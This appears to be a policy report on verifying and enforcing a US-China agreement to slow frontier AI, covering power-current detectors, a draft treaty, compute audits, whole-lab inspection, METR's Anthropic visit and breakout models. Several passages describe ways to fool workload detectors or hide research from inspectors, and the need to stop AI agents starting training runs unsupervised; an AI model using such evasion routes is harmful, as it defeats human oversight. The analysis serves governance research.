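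Electrical sensors have shown promise in one test. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained a small model, ran it or sat idle. A program learned the current patterns of permitted work, without seeing any from model training, and raised an alarm when the current departed from those patterns. It detected all 188 episodes of model training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds.

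This approach may also be harder to fool than a program that learns to recognise training from examples. Kimpson cites two such programs from 2026. In ordinary conditions, Gargiulo and Kulp's was 97% accurate and Rahman and Tajdari's was 98% accurate. Both programs' detection rates fell below 50% against some disguises that were not among their examples, although Gargiulo and Kulp restored theirs with a second test.

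Kimpson's program can learn to treat training as normal if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the permitted work. It then misses later violations. Inspectors can test for this by running some known training on the chip, but the test doesn't expose every kind of corruption. The experiment also used a model with only 168 million parameters and didn't include an operator who adjusted the disguise to fool this program.

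False alarms could become a problem in a real data centre. The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day, but a single alarm is too little evidence to establish the rate.

Estimates of how long these verification methods would take to develop vary. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with a serious effort. For features built into chips, Scher and colleagues accept an estimate of two to five years from 2025, or 2027 to 2030. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. If these estimates are right, the chips might not be ready until after the research that an agreement most needs to slow has been automated. IFP wants the government and industry to build shared test sites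 and one fully verifiable data centre to speed up development.

Governments could still agree to stop sooner. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) points out that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, since inspectors and satellites can confirm that a site is off more easily than what it is computing. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. Verification technology may therefore matter most for lowering the cost of an agreement, and so for making governments willing to sign it.

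### A draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have written a full treaty text that shows what counting and checking would involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. The rules for training depend on the number of operations:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
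| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

These limits are very low. Training DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous, and because better methods cut the FLOP needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year.

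Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Governments would give the coalition a register of these clusters, update it at least every 90 days, and announce any transfer 14 days in advance. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. Plants that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and data centres would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify.

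The draft also prohibits or controls research that could defeat these limits. This includes research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

A country that suspects a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the coalition's approval, and each country would accept up to 20 such inspections a year. But approval requires consensus on a council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would arouse suspicion, and both countries could keep using their own intelligence services, but inspectors would be denied the clearest evidence when they most needed it.

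Scher and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses in their July 2026 version. The agreement leaves chips and chip factories in place, so a country that abandoned it could start building superintelligence quickly. Scher and colleagues think that rebuilding might take such a country a decade or more if governments dismantled both, but they prefer to keep the benefits of existing AI. The draft also assumes that dangerous AI will continue to require a lot of training compute. A secret state project might escape detection, inspectors could leak sensitive information, and governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. Finally, the political will to sign such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

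The low cap also makes the draft much harder to verify than a limit near the frontier. Inspectors would have to find stocks of a few hundred chips, and satellites are of little use for that. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need about eight years to exceed it. But that cap would let companies keep training models far larger than DeepSeek-V3, and Scher and colleagues consider such training too dangerous.

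### Research or customer service?

Most of the draft's limits on compute apply to training. Inspectors would find it harder to enforce a cap on research compute or a waiting period, because these rules also restrict what companies do with finished models, and a chip doing research can look the same as one serving customers. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous research.

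The distinction between training and running a model is becoming less useful for checking how computing power is used. Inspectors could hinder traditional training by limiting the speed of connections between servers, since it needs far more communication than serving customers does. But *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model and scoring what it does, which needs little communication, so slow connections might barely delay it.

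Companies could instead report what they use their compute for and let auditors check the reports. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes this as the first step towards pacing. In the version by Larsen and Dean, a company logs each job's chip-hours, user, model and purpose, and auditors work out how much compute went to making models more capable. They don't think this basic system could withstand a company determined to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

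Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule being enforced. In Larsen and Dean's example, pacing reduces capability research from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. If the error is 6% of total compute, auditors could still tell whether the company had made most of that cut. They could not reliably enforce the 5% limit that Lifland and colleagues suggested in August, because a company measured at 5% might really be using 11%. They also could not enforce a strict cap on training runs this way, because for a company with a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month.

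Audits of this kind also depend on the chip count because, as Lifland notes, a company can get around almost any limit on research if it has compute that nobody effectively monitors. Even when the compute is monitored, auditors must judge whether a job described as customer service really is one. This is partly why AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors alongside the staff.

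## Can research inside a laboratory be checked?

A fixed cap on compute weakens over time, because better methods and data let developers train a stronger model with the same amount of compute. An agreement that lasts more than a year or two therefore has to keep lowering its cap or restrict the research itself. Inspectors enforcing a restriction on research would have to know what people and AI systems are working on, as well as how many chips they use.

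### How fast a fixed cap weakens

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. A model that takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 2 × 10²⁵ in a year and 6.7 × 10²⁴ in two years. Before the end of the fourth year it would take less than the cap, and a developer could train it legally. To prevent this, the parties would have to lower the cap to a third of its level every year and look for smaller and smaller hidden clusters. A thousand unregistered H100s would need nearly five years to train the model with today's methods, but only about six months with the methods of two years from now.

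Scher and colleagues assume roughly this threefold rate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers it too conservative. Its best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. If the need falls by a factor *g* each year, a run at the cap matches today's 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model after log 60 / log *g* years:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a run at the cap is worth after two years, in today's FLOP | Time until a run at the cap matches the 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model |
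|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 years |
| 3-fold (the example) | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10²⁶ | 1.8 years |
| 50-fold (high end) | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1 year |

The range is wide because companies often keep their training compute secret, and because models soon reach the top scores on any one benchmark, which makes it hard to compare them over long periods. The error bars on the published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a figure near the top of Epoch AI's range, though a reader replied that this was probably an overestimate.

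A cap might slow the decline, because some methods help more in larger runs. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, replacing an older design with a transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Some of the measured progress may therefore come from companies making their runs bigger, which a cap would stop. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) expects this effect to slow AI systems that improve their own software only slightly.

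Recent data from OpenAI could mean that methods are now improving faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses 13 of the company's models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. But larger training runs also reduce loss. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then did so just as two years of ordinary research produced results. If so, part of the drop came from a backlog of improvements and may not continue.

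An agreement could limit loss instead of FLOP. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes loss as a shared measure for OpenAI and its competitors. Better pretraining methods reduce loss, so a loss limit would not weaken as those methods improved. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A developer that had reached the limit could do more reinforcement learning, or look for better training methods while it waited.

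### Why ideas are harder to inspect than chips

A new training method may fit on a page. A researcher can copy it in seconds without anything going missing, and can remember it after deleting the file.

An inspector who searched a company's code for new algorithms would also miss many improvements, because they don't look like inventions. Epoch AI thinks better data may explain most of the progress. Researchers improve data by filtering out bad text, changing the mixture of sources or having existing models write new training material.

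Most of these methods are also useful for permitted work. A cheaper way to train a frontier model probably makes it cheaper to train a medical model or run a safety experiment. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a general dilemma of arms control, since states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Inspectors can measure the size of a training run, but they have to judge what an idea is for to decide whether it is permitted.

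AI agents may also run more experiments than inspectors can check. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 experiments a week, and an inspector can assess 20 a day. Checking them all would take 100 inspectors, or 1,000 if the agents became ten times as productive. Inspectors would have to concentrate on the largest jobs or let other AI systems do most of the reading. Concentrating on the largest jobs makes more sense if the most valuable methods prove useful only at large scale, as the transformer comparison suggests. But a developer that cheated could still make many smaller improvements through experiments that nobody checks.

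### Whole-lab inspection

Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety proposed a low-technology solution in AI Frontiers in August 2026. Under "whole-lab inspection", the United States and China would send inspectors into each other's frontier developers. The inspectors would have read-only access to everything, so they would see about as much as a company's head of information security.

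Inspectors would have access to internal messages, work logs, code and measurements of what the chips are doing. They could also walk through offices and data centres, examine the hardware and question staff about their work. They could use the company's own AI agents, or outside ones they trusted, to get through all the records, and follow up anything suspicious themselves.

To prevent AI systems from designing their own successors, inspectors would first check whether the jobs using the most compute are capability research. They would also track how much compute the company uses to run models internally. They could limit how long agents work without supervision and prevent agents from starting training runs or approving releases.

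The proposal also covers post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Inspectors could measure how much a model improved during these stages and check which skills the training data targets. They could then allow training for safety or medicine, for instance, while blocking training for coding or computer use.

Choussat and Khoja think governments could begin checking research now because companies already collect most of the necessary records. They say most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and save logs of experiments to keep track of compute. Inspectors would mainly need permission to read these records. They believe such inspections could support many years of slowdown while engineers developed better tools.

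Inspectors inside declared laboratories would not find a secret laboratory elsewhere. The proposal relies on chip counting to detect one, so smuggled chips are a weakness here too. Smuggled chips matter more as methods improve, because a smaller hidden cluster can do more.

Staff could also hide work inside a declared laboratory, for example by discussing it in person and labelling the experiments as something else. They would still need compute, and the logs would record its use. They would have to keep the logs, the code and several people's accounts consistent to deceive an inspector who compared them. That is difficult for a large training run but easier for a few small experiments.

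### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has already tried a cooperative version of this kind of inspection. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that two and a half full-time-equivalent staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI.

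Their access gave them evidence that outsiders could not have obtained. In August, Anthropic had said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was a speed-up of just under two times, and it considered more than two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but a reader of the private version would have known how close the company was to its own threshold.

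Even with this access, METR could not measure the speed precisely. It estimated about twice the historical rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

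A rule that limited progress to 1.5 times the old rate would be hard to enforce with evidence like this, since METR's range falls on both sides of the limit. Inspectors could more easily enforce rules about particular acts, such as an AI agent starting a training run without approval.

Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could at least examine the evidence first. But METR is an American nonprofit that agreed to keep secrets, whereas Chinese inspectors would work for a competitor's government and would have to tell it enough to justify their conclusions.

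### What inspectors would give away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom agree to limit arms mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance would also show a rival how to attack or outbuild them. Fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state could prove that it was complying by letting inspectors go anywhere.

Their model has one state that could arm secretly and another that watches it. In each period, the secret effort succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. Let *S* be what the two states save by having a deal, *G* what a successful cheat gains compared with being caught, and *k* the cost of the effort. Ignoring discounting, a deal can deter cheating only if

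[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If the secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, the watching state must detect it at least a third of the time. If the chance is 20%, the state must detect it at least 87.5% of the time. So as AI speeds up research, inspectors need to detect secret efforts more reliably.

Inspections can also reveal too much, in which case the inspecting state does better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman find that no deal is possible when deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe. If inspections revealed nothing useful except whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

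Model weights are easier to keep secret from inspectors than training methods. A model with 200 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 400 gigabytes. Inspectors don't need a copy, and a company could let them read records on machines that cannot send out large files. But to judge whether a training method is allowed, an inspector has to learn it. If inspectors read internal messages, a foreign intelligence service could also find out where the weights are and who guards them.

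The United States and China would worry about different losses. American companies are ahead, so they have more technical secrets to lose, and detailed reports to Beijing might erase a lead of a few months. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a state more when it controls its press and its facilities are close to its military or security services, because inspectors may learn things unrelated to the agreement. China could therefore be more reluctant to host inspectors, even if its companies had fewer technical secrets to protect.

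Choussat and Khoja reply that rivals can already get most of these secrets. Employees change jobs, publish research and describe breakthroughs in company-wide chats, and a determined state can bribe staff or hack suppliers. If they are right, inspections would reveal little new. But developers' leads of several months over their rivals suggest that some knowledge does not spread immediately. The reply would also be weaker if American companies improved their security, as Amodei and the AI Futures Project want them to.

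### Checking without reading everything

Several methods could reduce how much inspectors learn. A company could give them hashes of all its logs, which would reveal nothing about the contents but would expose any later change. Inspectors would then read only a random sample of the logs. When they re-ran a sampled job, the computer could report only whether the result matched the log. An AI system inside the company's building could read all the messages and code and report only suspected violations to inspectors.

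Nuclear experts have worked on the same problem. To check a warhead without learning its design, they developed "information barriers", which take detailed measurements but show inspectors only a yes or a no.

These methods work best when the question is simple. A hash can show that a company ran the code it declared, but somebody, or some AI system that both governments trust, still has to understand the code to tell whether it contains a forbidden improvement. A state might also tamper with the equipment. Choussat and Khoja accept that such tools can't yet withstand a hostile government, so they would start with human inspectors and add the tools later.

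### Missiles and plutonium

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and accepted very intrusive inspections. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in total. Up to 30 American inspectors could also live beside a missile plant at Votkinsk. The plant made a permitted missile with a stage that resembled one from a banned missile, so the inspectors used X-rays to tell them apart.

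Choussat and Khoja cite this era as evidence that rivals can admit each other's inspectors. Coe and Vaynman add that an earlier round of INF negotiations failed because the two governments thought inspections would reveal too much, and that the later round succeeded once that risk seemed small to them.

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The two countries carried out 328 before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020, and the inspections never resumed. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine. Inspections can therefore end because of a dispute unrelated to the weapons.

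The comparison between missiles and AI fails mainly because missiles are physical objects. Inspectors could count them, measure them and watch workers cut them up without having to learn how to build one. Nobody can destroy a training method that way once several people know it.

Inspectors at nuclear plants compare the amount of material that goes in with the amount that comes out. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. At a plant that separates 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1% could hide 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth, so the agency also uses cameras and seals. This kind of accounting can't detect the copying of an idea, because the laboratory still has the original.

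Coe and Vaynman compare two nuclear bans. Inspectors can check a ban on making bomb material because the work is done slowly at a few large plants. If the material were freely available, a ban on turning it into weapons would be much harder to check, because that work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise as conventional explosives testing. In AI, chip production resembles making the material, and research on training methods resembles turning it into weapons.

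### Staff who know

People inside a project can reveal what inspectors cannot see. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme for years. Coe and Vaynman write that outsiders discovered them only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to overthrow the regime. The inspections never reassured the world, and this failure contributed to the 2003 war.

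An agreement could make it easier for staff to report violations. If each of *n* people who know about a violation has an independent chance *p* of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 200 people and a 1% chance each, the chance of at least one report is 87%. If fear of prison reduces each person's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to 18%.

If each person's chance of reporting the project stays at 1% but only 20 people know about it, the chance that at least one reports it is also 18%. AI systems that do the work of large research teams would therefore make whistleblowing less reliable when it mattered most, because fewer people would know. A secret government project could also choose its staff for loyalty and watch them closely. An employee who reported to a rival country's inspectors might face espionage charges unless the agreement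 made such reports legal.

Inspectors can interview several people separately about the same job and compare their answers with the logs. Questions about facts, such as who approved a run, are likely to work better than questions about how much AI speeds up research. METR (2026) judged that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Inspectors would need to interview staff without a manager present, and even then some employees might tell their employer what the inspectors had asked.

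## Can a violation be answered in time?

Inspectors, satellites and informers can reveal a violation of an agreement, but they can't stop it. Whether the violator benefits from cheating depends on how the other parties respond and how soon.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a country gains *G* if it violates an agreement successfully. The others catch it in time with probability *p*, and then they cancel the gain and impose a penalty *F*. Cheating doesn't pay if *pF* ≥ (1 − *p*)*G*, or

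*F* ≥ *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

If the others respond too late to cancel the gain, the violator keeps the gain even if caught, so the penalty has to be at least *G*/*p*.

| Chance of catching the violator | Penalty needed if the response cancels the gain | Penalty needed if the violator keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times the gain | 10 times the gain |
| 50% | Equal to the gain | Twice the gain |
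| 90% | One-ninth of the gain | 1.1 times the gain |

The speed of the response to a violation hardly matters when detection is poor, but when detection is good, a late response makes the penalty needed for deterrence ten times as large. If the violator gains a permanent military advantage, the other parties may no longer be able to impose any penalty.

Doubts about whether the others will respond have the same effect as poor detection. If inspectors catch 90% of violations but governments act on only half of those, *p* is effectively 45%, and the penalty has to rise from a ninth of the gain to 1.2 times the gain. Governments sometimes fail to act on known offences. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025, the Trump administration was holding back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because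 it feared upsetting a trade truce.

### Breakout time

A response comes in time only if detecting the violation, agreeing on a response and carrying it out take less than the breakout time in total. If inspectors need three months to find a violation, governments need two more to agree on what it means and what to do, and the response takes another month to work, the breakout time must be longer than six months for the response to come in time.

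METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If the other parties took six months to respond to a violation, a violator that kept up this pace would increase its models' task length by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. Models that could do 27-hour tasks at the start could then do 86-hour tasks. A secret project would probably have fewer chips and move more slowly, unless it automated much of its research.

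*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the earlier model of racing developers to two countries. One is six months behind the other, and both stop capability research but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes capability research, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, because about 80% of its progress had come from ideas that leaked from the leader, and fewer are left to leak as the gap narrows. If leaks close a share δ of the gap *D* each month and the follower's own research adds a constant amount *a*, catching up takes ln(1 + δ*D*/*a*)/δ months.

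The breakout time gets shorter as the pause goes on, because both countries keep installing chips. With compute doubling every six months, the breakout time falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two. A response that takes six months would come in time after one year but too late after two, even though the visible gap between the countries' models had not changed.

Gan then asks how long both countries would pay for enough monitoring. In the main example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out successfully and 1 if both race. A country that breaks out gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, so by the inequality above, a 32% chance of getting caught in time is enough to deter it. As the breakout time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance of catching a violator, and their costs rise until one of the countries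 would rather race. With the costs Gan assumes, this happens after 18.9 months.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would pay for the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The response takes two months to carry out | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
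| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Nobody has measured these payoffs or costs, so the dates are only illustrations. Gan also assumes that a country loses as soon as its rival passes its frozen level, but in the example, a leader that restarts on schedule after 36 months still finishes first. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates, and it suggests that an agreement would last longer if it also limited the number of chips.

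Enough monitoring to deter a rational government would not reliably stop one that cheated anyway. At the 32% level, a breakout still succeeds 68% of the time. To cut that rate to 10% at the start of the pause, the countries would need six times as much monitoring, which is about 3.5 times the most they would pay for.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would require a much longer pause than the example supports. In its Plan A, as Gan describes it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and pause from 2035, when AI matches top human experts, until 2040.

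### Resuming the race

The simplest response to a violation is to start racing again. It needs no new weapons or sanctions, and the other parties can do it without consulting anyone. But the threat to resume racing deters violations only if the country making it would rather race than wait.

In Gan's main example, the leader would respond to cheating by racing, because racing is worth 1 and waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6. Those payoffs assume that a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. If the risk is 80%, as in Gan's simulation of the race, the leader would rather keep waiting, so the threat of racing doesn't deter the follower from cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk is low enough for the threat to work, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. When racing is more dangerous, both countries have more need of an agreement, but they can rely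 less on this threat to enforce it.

### Throttling and export controls

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring China into a mutual deal. The obvious way to slow Chinese developers is to restrict their access to American chips and computing.

An embargo works slowly, because a violator keeps the chips it already has. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity delays its catching up by only 1.3 months. Halving the flow of leaked ideas adds 2.9 months, so better security at American companies might do more than an embargo.

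A threat also needs something left to take away. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares American computing capacity with everything available to Chinese firms under two policies:

| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent American computing through US cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 3 or 5 to 1 |
| Enforce strict controls on chips, smuggling and rented computing | 12 to 1 | 5 to 17 to 1 |

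The ranges for 2030 depend on how many chips China can make itself. Strict controls slow China immediately but leave the United States little it could threaten to withhold later. Renting computing power to China gives it more now, but the United States could cut off access within days of a violation. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

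The United States has already used some of its leverage. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that in mid-November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese firms' access to rented computing in overseas data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it can buy under licence, as it tried to build its own. A threat to stop selling them would therefore have limited force. Past deals may also weaken the threat, because Chinese officials could reasonably expect to buy their way out of the next restriction. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling AI chips to China in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue.

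### Sabotage and shut-off keys

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a more forceful deterrent, "mutual assured AI malfunction", in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state that tried to gain dominance through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres.

Sabotage, unlike a renewed race, is useful to a country that is behind, and it can work quickly because one government can act alone. But the saboteur has to find the project first, which is hard if it runs on a small hidden cluster. The violator can repair the damage from a cyberattack or keep backups elsewhere. Bombing a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, and the attacking government might have mistaken permitted work for a violation.

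Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, mentions a gentler alternative in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding them. This would be fast and reversible, but it would not stop chips built without the lock, and each country would have to give its rival the power to shut down part of its economy. Finke assumes that the parties won't have such keys, in which case major powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

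### The American and Chinese positions

A pause that froze both countries' capabilities would keep China in second place for as long as it lasted. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a deal that does this permanently. Gan's model gives some idea of how much being behind matters. In its main example, each country expects to win half of the control at stake in a race, and the agreement lasts 18.9 months. If the follower expected only 40%, it would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last 2.9 months.

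China's Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's September call for pacing as "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer attributes the dismissal partly to fear that the United States wants to contain China's economy. He thinks China may change its position if its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

President Trump objects for the opposite reason. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that on 26 September, just after a three-day summit with Xi, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared warnings about AI to "hoaxes". He also rejected working with China on AI: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." On 19 November, in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according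 to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The two governments have still agreed to talk, but their September statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit the new AI dialogue only to exchanging views on "risks and benefits". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear which events would justify using the incident channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A working channel could shorten the time governments need to agree on how to interpret a suspicious training run. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that the two sides will speed up work on military crisis communications.

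After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This would extend a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden on the use of nuclear weapons, described in China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as wanting AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. Neither account includes a limit on development or a way to check compliance.

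Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls also remain open. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

A smaller step might be possible before either government accepts a limit. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the two governments tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. Both could then judge better when restraint was necessary, and inspectors would later have a baseline for their findings. Trump's objection to opening up while ahead applies to this step too.

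### Agreements between companies

American companies could try to agree among themselves first, but antitrust law may prohibit it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds of agreement, including those between competitors to limit output, without considering any justification. A joint pause looks like one of these, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

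The risk depends on the design:

- If each company decides for itself to pause, even under public pressure, there is no agreement to prosecute.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- If the companies formally agree to pause together, the risk is much higher.

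The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for defectors, would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed.

Companies could argue that they were protecting the public, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an association of engineers, which had claimed that price competition would make buildings less safe. Felstead acknowledges that a court might treat catastrophic AI risk differently. Still, a company could face years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

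The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are reviewing their guidance on collaboration between competitors and could use it to explain which safety agreements they would tolerate. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution to the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal order to stop are not conspiring. A law like the one Amodei proposes could therefore solve that problem and also punish violators.

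The law offers little remedy when a company drops a voluntary pledge. A public promise is generally not a contract, and regulators usually have a case only if the company misleads customers or investors. The White House accord adds little, as it has no penalties. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

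In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped its commitments to pause, so better monitoring would not have helped. When a violation is certain to be detected but its gain cannot be cancelled, the penalty has to equal the whole gain to deter it. The available penalties are the loss of staff, customers and reputation, but Anthropic's revenue still grew by nearly half in the third quarter.

### How an agreement would end

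Finke examined the termination clauses of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None set out criteria for ending the treaty because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly explain how a country can leave. An AI agreement would need such criteria if its members hoped to resume development once it was safe.

Finke considers conditions for raising a cap on training compute and grades each one:

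| Condition | Tracks the real danger | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Safety research and society's preparations have progressed | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
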